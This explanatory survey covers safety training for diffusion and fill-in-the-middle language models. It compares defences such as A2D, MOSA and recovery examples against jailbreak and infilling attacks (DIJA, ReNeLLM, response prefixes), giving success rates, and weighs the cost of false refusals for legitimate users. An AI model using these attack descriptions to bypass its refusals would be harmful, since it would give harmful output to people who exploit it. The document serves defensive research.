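A2D, short for "any-order, any-step defense", changes what the model learns to write in the gaps of a harmful text. Jeung and colleagues used two kinds of training example: harmful requests with harmful answers, and harmless or harmful requests with safe answers worth keeping.

1. The software picks a request and its answer, and a random masking rate.
2. It masks tokens at random anywhere in the answer.
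3. If the answer is safe, the correct prediction for each mask is the original word, as in ordinary training. If the answer is harmful, the correct prediction for every mask is the end-of-text marker.
4. The model predicts the masked tokens, and training adjusts it towards the correct predictions.

Suppose the harmful answer is the fake bank e-mail, and the masks hide the words "password" and "today" and a comma. Ordinary training would teach the model to restore all three. A2D teaches it to put an end marker in each place, even in place of the comma, so the method needs no labels for individual words. But it does not train the model to leave one passage blank in an otherwise harmless document, which a coding agent would need to do when only one string in a program is harmful.

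Random masking makes the lesson general. Over many steps, the model learns to stop when almost nothing is visible, when the answer is half finished and when one word is missing, so it cannot rely on the opening positions. Jeung and colleagues describe the result as a harm detector built into every prediction. If h is the model's estimated probability that the text is harmful, then approximately

P(end marker | visible text) ≈ h

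P(any other token v | visible text) ≈ (1 − h) × P_ordinary(v | visible text)

If the ordinary model would give the missing word a probability of 0.80 and h is 0.98, the word's probability falls to 0.016. Harmful text on both sides of a gap makes an ordinary refusal less likely, but here it raises h and makes stopping more likely.

The end marker suits this purpose because diffusion models already produce many in a row to fill unused space after short answers. Jeung and colleagues also tried an unused symbol, the word "the" and the word "claim". All three gave some protection, but the model scored between 55.3% and 60.5% with these on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% with the end marker.

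#### Stopping early

The probability of the end marker can serve as a warning signal while the model writes. This probability is high from the first round when a request is openly harmful. If the request is disguised, the model may begin to answer, and the probability rises sharply when the text becomes harmful.

The software can also check the signal after the model's first prediction, before the model writes anything. It stops if the end marker's probability at the leftmost masked position exceeds a threshold. It checks only that position because end markers also follow a harmless one-word answer. This method speeds up only the requests the model refuses. On 520 harmful requests, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals 6 times as fast, and the model wrongly refused 1.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast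 but caused somewhat more false refusals.

In a document, an end marker leaves the gap empty. The software can read the marker's probability, so it could also show the user that the model declined to fill the gap rather than failed to find a suggestion.

#### Safety and usefulness

Jeung and colleagues added A2D to three models that already had some safety training. They tested the models with 160 HarmBench requests, each asked directly and through four attacks, including DIJA. The table compares each model before and after A2D. The last three columns are average scores on ordinary tests, where higher is better.

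| Model | Average attack success | DIJA success | General knowledge | Mathematics and science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 82.9% | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 |
| LLaDA with A2D | 6.8% | 1.3% | 66.2 | 40.6 | 35.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 82.7% | 66.4 | 46.9 | 32.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 with A2D | 9.1% | 3.5% | 66.9 | 44.8 | 35.6 |
| Dream | 40.2% | 84.4% | 63.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| Dream with A2D | 2.8% | 0.0% | 62.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |

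Training on gaps nearly eliminated the failure, while more of the usual refusal training, on harmful requests from the same dataset, barely reduced harmful infilling. Training LLaDA to answer these requests with full refusals reduced harmful answers to direct requests from 14.6% to 5.0%, but DIJA's success rate fell only from 82.9% to 79.6%. On Dream, DIJA's rate rose slightly, from 84.4% to 85.4%.

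A2D was less effective against attacks that disguised their harmful aim. ReNeLLM, which presents a harmful request as a different kind of task, still succeeded in 9% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. This is consistent with A2D acting as a built-in harm detector, which can stop the model only if it detects the harm. Attacks that explicitly discouraged the model from ending its answer did no better than the plain version of ReNeLLM.

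The evidence on false refusals is more mixed than the paper suggests. With A2D, the models complied with all the XSTest prompts. Jeung and colleagues also tested the models on 70 long prompts that look harmful but aren't. LLaDA answered 39 of them before A2D and 33 after, LLaDA 1.5 went from 32 to 38, and Dream went from 10 to 9. A2D didn't consistently make the models refuse more of these prompts, but it also didn't fix their existing tendency to refuse them.

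Both tests of false refusals used chat requests, so they don't show how often A2D leaves a gap empty in a crime novel or a security manual. A developer of a writing tool would also need to know that.

Each training step takes about as much computation as ordinary refusal training and a third as much as the preference-based method in the comparison. The amount of data is unclear, because the main text gives 30,000 examples while the appendix lists 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful.

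### Repairs that change only the decoding

A2D requires retraining. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, instead propose changing how the model chooses which predictions to keep. They had observed that LLaDA and Dream often come close to refusing and then don't. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a word associated with refusals was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but the model kept such a word in only 4.1% of them. In safe answers, this refusal signal lasted an average of 21 rounds before the model kept a word, compared with 7 in unsafe ones.

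Their method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, acts only in the early rounds and on opening positions that are still masked. It inserts the likeliest refusal word at a position if the following conditions hold for three rounds in a row:

- the combined probability of the refusal words exceeds a threshold
- it also exceeds, by a set margin, the combined probability of words that typically begin a compliant answer
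- at least one refusal word is among the model's top candidates for that position.

The improvements were much smaller than A2D's. On HarmBench, DIJA's success rate fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% for Dream. Scores on mathematics problems and news classification fell by at most half a point, but those tasks contain few sensitive requests, so they are a weak test for false refusals. False refusals are a concern because Dream's list of refusal words includes "really" and "information", and Wang and colleagues used only programming problems to screen the list for ordinary words.

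Reported success rates vary too much between papers to compare reliably. For DIJA on the original LLaDA with StrongREJECT requests, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 8.6%, Jeung and colleagues 82.1% and Ma and colleagues 83.1%. Different judges or settings may explain some of this difference. Only the before-and-after figures within each paper are comparable.

The method also suits chat better than documents. It cannot act when the caller has already filled the opening positions. If the gap is near the beginning of a document, such as a letter, it would insert "sorry" into the user's text.

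Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, instead steer the model away from a collection of known harmful texts. In simplified form, the new prediction is

p_safe = p + β × (p − p_unsafe)

where p is the model's prediction, p_unsafe is the prediction suggested by the harmful texts, and β grows as the partly written answer comes to resemble them. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.40, the harmful texts suggest 0.70 and β is 0.5, the word's probability falls to 0.25. The formula is exact in theory, but the working version uses several approximations, and Yusuf and colleagues say it is not a safety certificate.

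On LLaDA, the method reduced the success rate of an attack called PAD from 45.6% to 29.6%, but DIJA's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. A collection of complete harmful texts may not help much when the caller has already fixed most of the words. As a side effect, LLaDA's refusal rate on direct requests fell from 87.4% to 6.6%, while its rate of harmful answers stayed near 4%. Most outputs were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, and could have been anything from useful safe answers to broken text. Yusuf and colleagues caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style.

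DiffuGuard, an earlier defence that looks for unsafe passages during decoding and regenerates them, worked much better on Dream than on LLaDA. In the same tests, it cut DIJA's success rate from 61.7% to 6.4% on Dream, but only from 59.5% to 51.7% on LLaDA.

### Where in the answer to train

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) argues that safety training for diffusion models should concentrate on the middle of the answer. In left-to-right models, attackers and defenders both try to control the opening words. Xie and colleagues found that attackers have much less control over the middle of a diffusion model's answer than over its start. When they optimised prompts to make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase, they succeeded in 33% of cases at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. They attribute this to LLaDA's tendency to fill answers roughly from left to right, although it can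 fill positions in any order.

MOSA uses reinforcement learning to train a diffusion language model to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens of its answer to a harmful request. The reward is the log-probability of a refusal sentence at its most probable position in that range, minus the same quantity for a harmful sentence. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The refusal ends with an end-of-text marker, so an answer that starts with harmful content is cut short.

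Xie and colleagues also trained a second copy of LLaDA in the same way, except that they rewarded refusals in the opening. Across eight attacks and two collections of requests, the attack success rate was 57% to 80% for the original model, 22% to 36% for the copy trained on the opening, and 2% to 15% for the copy trained on the middle. This is good evidence that the position of a trained refusal matters. MOSA scored at most 2.4 points below the original model on mathematics, general knowledge and coding.

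Xie and colleagues' other main argument conflicts with later findings. They inserted fixed phrases into LLaDA's answers and found that phrases placed later did more to produce harmful output. Wang and colleagues found the reverse. When they placed a fixed compliant sentence at the start of the answer, LLaDA gave unsafe answers to 93.9% of harmful requests, compared with 51.1% when the sentence came a quarter of the way through and 29.7% when it came three-quarters of the way through.

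The wording may explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a next step in the middle, so position and wording changed together. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence at every position, which makes theirs the better test of position. They also found that the earliest rounds matter separately from position. A refusal sentence fixed in place before the first round made the base version of LLaDA safer even near the end of the answer, cutting unsafe answers from 86.3% to 41.9%. It worked best at the start, where the rate fell to 7.7%.

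In chat, where a user can only send a request, the opening of the response can be the wrong place to put all the safety training even if it has the most influence, because attackers also have the most control there. In an editor, the caller can fix the middle of a text as easily as the beginning, though none of the eight attacks in Xie and colleagues' tests did so. If the caller's text occupies the 20th to 60th positions, it blocks a refusal trained to appear there, just as text fixed at the beginning blocks a refusal trained to appear in the opening. A2D avoids this weakness by training every position.

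### How well the defences have held

Two studies from 2026 tested A2D against newer attacks. Ma and colleagues trained their own A2D version of Dream, which cut DIJA's success rate from 79% to 26%. Jeung and colleagues had reported 0%. The adaptive attack designed by Ma and colleagues still succeeded 85% of the time. Their version may have been weaker than the original, so the original's exact result could differ. Still, the experiment shows that a near-zero success rate for one attack is poor evidence about attacks that adapt.

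In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) considered an attacker who can alter the unfinished text between rounds. The attack succeeded on 76.1% of HarmBench requests against the ordinary LLaDA and 89.9% against a version with A2D. Singh argues that the A2D version did worse because a refusal in words leaves text in the answer that works against the attack, whereas A2D's end markers leave none. Against the ordinary model, the attack succeeded least often on chemical and biological requests, at 42.1%, which Singh suggests may reflect more safety training on those topics.

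This attack requires much more access than an editor gives its users. Mainly people who run an open model on their own computers could use it, and they could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Singh points out that Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, shows users its intermediate text, but users who can see that text can't necessarily change it.

Singh also tested a check that compares the unfinished text with what the model had been about to write. It detected all 50 attacks and raised no false alarms, though with 50 cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 94%. The check looks for changes made partway through generation, so it would not detect harmful text that a caller supplied from the start, as in DIJA or ordinary infilling.

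### What carries over to left-to-right models

The formula for filling a gap applies to any model that uses the text on both sides, so models trained on fill-in-the-middle should have the same difficulty with a harmful suffix. Fixed text before the gap is also a problem for both kinds of model. When Singh fixed the start of the answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a left-to-right chat model, the attack success rate was 72.3%, close to the 76.1% for LLaDA.

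The end marker is the part of A2D that transfers most easily to fill-in-the-middle models, because they already produce one when they finish a gap. They also always start with the gap's first token, so a tool could check the end marker's probability at that point and decline before any text reached the file. The tool would have to allow for gaps that need no text, where an immediate end marker is correct.

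Jeung and colleagues tried a simple version on two left-to-right chat models, training them to produce the end marker directly after harmful text. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Form of the request | Qwen-2.5-7B before | Qwen-2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Reworded repeatedly (PAIR) | 11.9% | 11.3% | 42.5% | 29.4% |
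| Disguised as another task (ReNeLLM) | 47.5% | 5.0% | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Harmful opening already fixed | 47.5% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% |

The last row is closest to infilling, and the training eliminated that failure in both models. Disguised requests remained a problem, especially for Llama. The trial used no text after the gap, so it does not show whether the models would stop when a harmful suffix is present. It also includes no reported results for harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the models had started to stop too often.

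The decoding repairs transfer less well. Refusal-Aware Early Commitment fills some positions sooner than others, which a left-to-right model cannot do. Training a chat model to recover after a harmful opening is roughly equivalent to MOSA's refusal in the middle of an answer, but many gaps in an editor are shorter than 20 tokens and would end before the refusal began.

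## Training models to behave safely in every mode

A developer who wants a model to refuse to fill harmful gaps or make harmful edits can serve a model that already refuses in chat, add training examples for the other modes, or teach the model why it should refuse and test whether it applies those reasons in every mode. Researchers have tried parts of all three approaches, but mostly in chat. The closest test of gap-filling is in A2D, which used diffusion models.

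### Serving a model that already refuses

Many autocomplete tools run on base models, so the most direct change is to use an instruction-tuned model instead. Infilling markers conflict with the chat template, so Zhang and colleagues use search-and-replace infilling, which treats filling a gap as an edit.

The tool puts a placeholder comment at the cursor and lets the model change only the placeholder and ten lines of code around it. The model first copies the lines it is going to change into a search block, and then writes the new version in a replace block. If the averaging function had lost its loop, the reply would look like this:

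```
search:
    total = 0
    (placeholder)
    return total / len(numbers)
replace:
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

Copying the old lines makes the model locate the gap before it writes. It also lets the model correct mistakes next to the gap, which it cannot do with fill-in-the-middle. The format helps with safety because the model replies in the assistant's turn, where it can decline in words. If the reply contains no replace block, the tool has nothing to insert.

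Zhang and colleagues tested the format with two levels of the attack that Cheng and colleagues had used on Copilot and Amazon Q. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model and format | Direct attack | More complex attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base, fill-in-the-middle | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction-tuned, search-and-replace | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, base, fill-in-the-middle | 98.2% | 95.4% |
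| DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned, search-and-replace | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but each comparison changed the weights and the format together. Separating their effects requires safety results for both kinds of model in both formats, and Zhang and colleagues report none for a base model with search-and-replace or for an instruction-tuned model with infilling markers. Their appendix adds only completion scores.

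They credit the chat models' existing refusal training. This is the more likely explanation, since a base model has few refusals to elicit in any format. The missing tests still matter for choosing a product. A developer could switch to the instruction-tuned weights and keep the infilling format if that model also resisted the attacks with infilling markers. Otherwise, the developer would have to change the format too.

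The attacks also placed harmful requests inside code files, and instruction-tuned models have learned to refuse such requests. A half-written malicious program contains no request, and the chat models in RMCBench rarely refused to complete one, so the low rates in the table may not hold when a model fills a gap in such a program. Some attacks may also have failed because the model couldn't complete the code, not because it refused. Zhang and colleagues did not count refusals separately or include harmless look-alikes, so their results can't separate the two.

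### Good completions and tested safety in one model

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own models, called SRI-Coder, for the format. They used 20,000 infilling examples, 60,000 general coding instructions and 100 safety examples. Two-fifths of the infilling examples were missing a whole function body, and the rest were split equally between missing logical blocks, random spans and single lines. The table shows the share of gaps that the 32-billion-parameter models filled correctly. The first three tests require an exact match with the original code, while the last two mostly run the completed code.

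| Test | Base, fill-in-the-middle | Instruction-tuned, search-and-replace | SRI-Coder, search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 57.1% | 44.4% | 57.6% |
| RepoEval | 51.6% | 44.8% | 54.4% |
| CrossCodeLongEval | 36.8% | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| ExecRepoBench | 25.7% | 46.0% | 61.6% |
| SAFIM | 70.0% | 54.4% | 69.9% |

SRI-Coder matched or beat the base model on every test, but Zhang and colleagues report no attack results for it. The safety figures for Qwen are for the standard instruction-tuned model, which completed code worse than the base model on four of the five tests. SRI-Coder may not be as safe as that model, because Zhang and colleagues trained it from base weights to keep earlier tuning from affecting their results. It therefore started without any refusals learned from chat tuning and had only what it learned from 100 examples whose content the paper does not describe.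 The team also chose not to filter the missing code by content, so any malicious code in the training data would have counted as a correct answer.

DeepSeek-V3 comes closer to combining the two. Its instruction-tuned version had the lowest attack success rates and matched 56.1% of the missing code on CrossCodeEval, compared with 61.9% for its base version. But it has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, so it is expensive to use for suggestions that must arrive within half a second. Some other chat models cannot use the search-and-replace format reliably. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 43.8% with plain-language prompts to 6.8% with search-and-replace, and Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini models often left the placeholder out of the search block.

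An obvious next experiment would be to train an instruction-tuned model on search-and-replace examples and then repeat the attacks. However, the training might weaken the refusals it was meant to preserve. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 23.4% with conversation summaries and to 15.4% with database queries. The rate for Gemma-7B hardly changed, so the risk varies between models.

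Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its answer. With this penalty, the attack success rate after training on summaries was 3.2%, and summary quality fell only from 51.7 to 50.1 on a standard score. The method may work less well for search-and-replace, because the model has to learn to open its reply with a search block and the penalty discourages changes to those opening tokens.

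### Turning chat refusals into gaps and edits

A developer who keeps the existing model can train it on safety examples in the modes that refusal training left out. A set of harmful chat requests and refusals, such as a request for the fake bank e-mail and the model's refusal, is a good starting point because it already covers the harms the developer cares about.

1. For a gap, the developer cuts a copy of the e-mail into prefix, middle and suffix, and arranges the prefix and suffix with infilling markers. The correct output is the end marker, which leaves the gap empty.
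2. For an edit, a clumsy draft of the e-mail goes into the user's turn with a request to polish it. The correct output is a refusal that offers to help with an honest message.
3. For a coding agent, the e-mail becomes an empty string in the middle of a program that sends messages. The correct output is the working program with a marked placeholder, and an explanation in chat.
4. Each example gets a harmless twin, such as the genuine bank notice about a new card. The correct output is the completion, edit or program the user wanted.

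The harmless twins should resemble the harmful texts as closely as possible. If only the fraudulent e-mails mention a bank, the model can learn to leave gaps empty whenever it sees the word "bank". The set also needs harmful-looking texts that the model should process, such as a hateful leaflet that a moderator wants translated. Otherwise the edit examples would teach the model to refuse whenever it sees harmful text.

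Ordinary infilling training teaches the model to predict the whole rearranged document. If the document is a fraudulent e-mail, that would train the model to write the fraudulent text around the gap, so the developer should calculate the loss on the output alone.

The mix below is an illustration with 20,000 examples, based on 200 harmful aims.

| Form | Harmful examples | Correct output | Harmless twins |
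|---|---|---|---|
| Question in chat | 200 | A refusal with a reason | 200 |
| Gap with infilling markers | 200 | The end marker at once | 400 |
| Gap that the model has begun to fill | 200 | The end marker at that point | 200 |
| Draft to polish | 200 | A refusal with an offer of honest help | 400 |
| String in a program, written by an agent | 200 | A placeholder and an explanation | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,400 |

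The other 17,600 examples are ordinary tasks, half of them infilling and half chat and editing. The infilling and editing examples have extra matched counterparts because mistakes in those modes are hard to notice.

Even so, the harmful gaps could easily have too little influence. In infilling format, the mix contains 400 examples that should end at once and 9,400 that should contain text. If a normal completion has 40 tokens, the 400 end markers make up about 0.1% of all the output tokens in that format:

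400 / (400 + 9,400 × 40) ≈ 0.001

A developer who averages the loss over tokens would give these examples almost no weight. Averaging over examples instead would raise their share to about 4%.

No published experiment has trained a fill-in-the-middle model on a mix like this and tested it on both harmful and harmless gaps. The proportions are a guess, so a developer would have to adjust them by testing. The edit examples have more support because *Cross-Task Defense* used similar training.

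### Preferring an empty gap to a harmful one

The examples above show the model what to write. Preference training also shows it what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)) − log (P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))])

where P is the probability from the model in training, P_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. For a harmful gap, the preferred output would be an immediate end marker and the rejected output would be the harmful text. The harmless twin reverses the preference, with the normal completion preferred to an empty gap.

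At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the empty completion ten times as likely as before and the harmful one a tenth as likely. With β at 0.1, multiplying the bracket by β gives about 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, used this kind of training on gaps to improve code quality. They blanked out functions, loops and conditions in solutions to 5,000 programming problems, had the model fill each gap five times, and ran the results against test cases. Each training pair matched a completion that failed with a similar one that passed.

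Ren and colleagues calculated the loss only on the missing part. When one wrong line makes a program fail, ordinary preference training also penalises the correct code after it, because that code is part of the rejected output. Including the suffix in the loss lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, their hardest test, from 10.8% to 8.2%. The same precaution makes sense for safety, because a harmful gap and its harmless counterpart may share much of the surrounding text.

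They also presented half the pairs with infilling markers and half as chat. The model trained on this mixture scored 10.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 9.7% for infilling alone and 8.6% for chat alone, so training on one format evidently did not replace training on the other. But they only tested the model on writing whole programs, so the results don't show whether it became better at filling gaps, and they did not measure safety.

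Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, used preference pairs for safety. They studied models that can only output valid code and so cannot refuse in words. Across ten models, this restriction raised the success rate of harmful requests by over 30 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that a model may comply partly because its output has no place for a refusal.

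Zhang, Lu and Li's remedy, CodeShield, trains the model to rank a refusal in words first, harmless code second and harmful code last. The harmless code consists of varied snippets from a large public collection, unrelated to the request. They argue that one standard refusal comment would be too narrow, because the safe behaviour would depend on a construction that the output format may not allow. They report that attacks on the CodeShield-trained model with restricted output succeeded less often than attacks on the original model with unrestricted output, and that performance on ordinary coding tests fell only slightly.

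Inserting unrelated code into someone's file would be a bad way to decline, because the code could break the program or go unnoticed. Ranking the possible responses would still transfer well to autocomplete. A model could learn to prefer a message outside the document, then an empty gap, with harmful text last, so that it declines in the best way each tool allows. Researchers have not yet tested such a ranking for filling gaps.

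### Giving infilling an instruction

Preference pairs can't convey the programmer's intent to the model, and the plain infilling format has no section for stating it. Sun and colleagues added a fourth section to the format that could help. They fine-tuned two base models on about 123,000 code samples, each with one to three lines missing and GPT-4.1's one-sentence description of those lines.

In one of their experiments, they rewrote the instructions to contradict the code around the gap. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder followed the instructions in 54.4% of cases, and the fine-tuned version in 80.9%. Moderate fine-tuning can therefore make a model more likely to follow instructions that conflict with the surrounding code, at least when those instructions are harmless.

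The improvement depended on putting the instructions in a separate section. When Sun and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on the same instructions written as ordinary comments, its score on short Python functions fell from 84.6% to 79.0%. With the separate section, it rose to 93.6%.

A tool could use this section to give the model a standing rule, much like a system prompt, such as leaving a gap empty if the missing text would complete a fraud. The section could also make infilling less safe, because a model that follows instructions more closely may follow harmful ones more closely too. Sun and colleagues recognise this risk but leave safety training for instructed infilling to future work, so neither effect has been measured.

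Models can also learn to control how much they write. *C3-Bench* (2026) tested whether models complete only the amount of code that an instruction specifies, such as part of a line, a set number of lines or one loop. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B did so in 8.0% of cases, compared with 66.8% for a version fine-tuned on 200,000 synthetic examples. The result suggests that small models can learn to stop early, although writing nothing when the missing text would be harmful requires a harder judgement.

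### Recovery examples

Recovery examples teach a model to turn away from harmful text that is already under way. Qi and colleagues introduced them to counter shallow safety alignment. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The model learns to write the refusal directly after the harmful beginning:

loss = −log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

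For the fake bank e-mail, the answer might begin "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual activity" and then switch to "I can't help with this message". Training excludes the harmful beginning from the loss so that the model does not learn to write it.

Qi and colleagues used 256 of these examples to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further. In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers to keep its other behaviour stable. The training reduced the attack success rate from 42.1%–57.0% to 2.8%–4.5% when a caller fixed between 5 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

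These examples all begin at the start of an answer, so they help less against harmful text further in. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained a model on harmful passages in other positions. For each request, they took a refusal and tried inserting a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random places. At each place they calculated

margin = average log-probability of the harmful continuation − average log-probability of the best restarted refusal

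and trained the model to resume refusing at the place with the largest margin, where it was most inclined to go on with the harmful text. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Passage inside a refusal | Passage at the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% to 85.8% | 75.3% to 84.3% |
| Recovery at the opening | 18.4% to 34.3% | 3.8% to 20.9% |
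| Recovery at later positions | 2.7% to 5.9% | 6.5% to 21.2% |

Training on additional ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable both at the opening and at later positions. Recovery training worked best at the positions it covered. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it showed the same pattern for passages inside a refusal. For Gemma, though, attacks at the opening succeeded more often after training at later positions (13.8% to 29.2%) than after training at the opening (7.1% to 22.6%). Developers should probably train at both positions.

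All of this work was done in chat, where the user's turn stated the harmful aim. A fill-in-the-middle prompt has no such statement, and the text after the gap also makes the model more likely to fill it. A recovery example for this mode would show the model harmful text on both sides of the gap, perhaps with part of the middle already written, and train it to stop by producing the end marker. The closest trial, by Jeung and colleagues on two chat models, had no text after the gap.

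If the model stops halfway through a harmful passage, such as a fraudulent message, the tool also has to discard what the model has already written, or that part will stay in the file.

### Training each mode or teaching reasons

Writing training examples for every mode takes a lot of work, and new modes keep appearing. A developer would prefer to teach a model once why it should not help with fraud and have it apply that lesson whether it is chatting, filling a gap in a text or writing code.

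The best evidence that this might work comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026), which describes experiments on older Claude models. After the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results on separate audits.

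The last finding suggests a risk with the data mix above. A model trained on hundreds of harmful gaps could learn to recognise that kind of gap and do well on a test made the same way, without becoming safer in other documents.

Other evidence suggests that what a model learns in one context often doesn't carry over to others. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The recovery results show the same pattern on a small scale, since practice at the start of an answer gave much less protection later in the answer.

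Skills can be just as tied to a format. SRI-Coder's fine-tuning data contained completion tasks only in the search-and-replace format. The model matched 57.6% of the missing code on CrossCodeEval in that format, but only 11.3% when Zhang and colleagues described the gap in plain language. The standard instruction-tuned model matched 23.4% with the same plain-language prompts. Similarly, a model trained on refusals only in chat may not refuse as reliably in other formats.

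Kutasov and colleagues' results support teaching models reasons, but they do not justify leaving out examples in each mode. They tested how a model acts in a dilemma it can read about and consider, whereas an autocomplete model is given part of a file and has to start writing code immediately. Reasons are more likely to help with editing and coding agents, where the model reads an instruction, can explain its response, and has to respond according to the purpose of the text.

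No published experiment has compared the two approaches on filling gaps or making edits. A developer could compare them by training three copies of one model on the same total amount of text. The first would train on harmful and harmless examples in each mode, the second on documents and conversations that explain why the form of a request does not change the harm, and the third on both. The explanations could include advice modelled on Anthropic's experiment, such as telling a programmer how an autocomplete tool should treat a half-written fraud.

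The comparison would be most informative if the developer kept one mode out of the training. If the copies trained on chat, drafts and agents also left harmful gaps empty, the training would have generalized to infilling. If only the copy trained on gaps did so, the developer would know that each new mode needs its own examples.

### What the training costs

Safety training for infilling could damage completions in ways that a simple test does not reveal. In a control experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on their code samples without the instruction section. The model's score on short Python functions barely changed, from 91.0% to 90.8%, but its score on gaps in real projects fell from 18.4% to 0.4%. Their samples were unrelated to safety, but a safety dataset is also likely to consist of short, artificial texts. Developers should therefore test the trained model on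 gaps in large projects before releasing it.

False refusals are likely to outnumber correct ones even in a good model, because harmful gaps are rare. Suppose one gap in 10,000 is harmful, and the model leaves 95% of harmful gaps and 0.5% of harmless ones empty. Out of 10,000 gaps, it would on average leave about one harmful gap and 50 harmless ones empty, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

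Whether a false refusal rate of 0.5% is acceptable depends on the mode. A programmer who misses 50 suggestions out of 10,000 loses little, but the harm is much greater for a crime writer whose tool stops working whenever a character makes a threat, or a crisis worker who can't get a message translated. The mistakes would mostly affect people like these last two. Measuring false refusals only on ordinary documents would hide this, which is another reason to include harmless documents that closely resemble harmful ones in both training and testing.

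Delay depends on how the model declines. An immediate end marker is the fastest output an infilling model can give. In Sun and colleagues' test with real projects, their instruction section made the input 0.04% longer. Zhang and colleagues found that search-and-replace was almost as fast as fill-in-the-middle for models of the same size, even though the model has to copy lines before changing them. The larger delays come from moving to a bigger chat model or having the model reason about safety before each suggestion. A pause of a second or two is usually acceptable in an editing tool but not in autocomplete.

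## Safeguards around the model

A provider can also reduce harm without changing the model's weights by choosing which interfaces to offer, filtering the text that enters and leaves the model, and reviewing accounts and finished files. These measures work only when the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with any prompt format and without the filters.

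### Which interfaces to offer

Some interfaces let a caller avoid an ordinary chat prompt. A text-completion endpoint continues raw text without adding a chat template. A fill-in-the-middle endpoint takes a prefix and a suffix. A response-prefix feature lets the caller write the opening words of the model's answer.

In the Huawei study *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues tested response prefixes on 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They added the same text either to the end of the user's message or to the start of the model's answer. Adding it to the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when models answered directly and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Adding it to the start of the answer raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively.

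For direct answers, the response prefix made attacks succeed 3.4 times as often, which implies a rise from about 17% to about 59%. In the worst case, the success rate against Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. The added text was the same in both places, so the difference must come from whether it was before or after the assistant's marker. Earlier experiments had shown this weakness in small models from 2023 and 2024, and Li and colleagues found it in models released as late as December 2025.

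Reasoning gave some protection. On one collection of requests, GPT-OSS-120B produced no harmful responses when it reasoned first, but 35.2% when it answered directly.

Li and colleagues also ran eight tests on seven commercial models, testing DeepSeek V3.2 twice through different interfaces. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench collection that produced harmful output.

| Model | Plain request | With the attack |
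|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat with a response prefix | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

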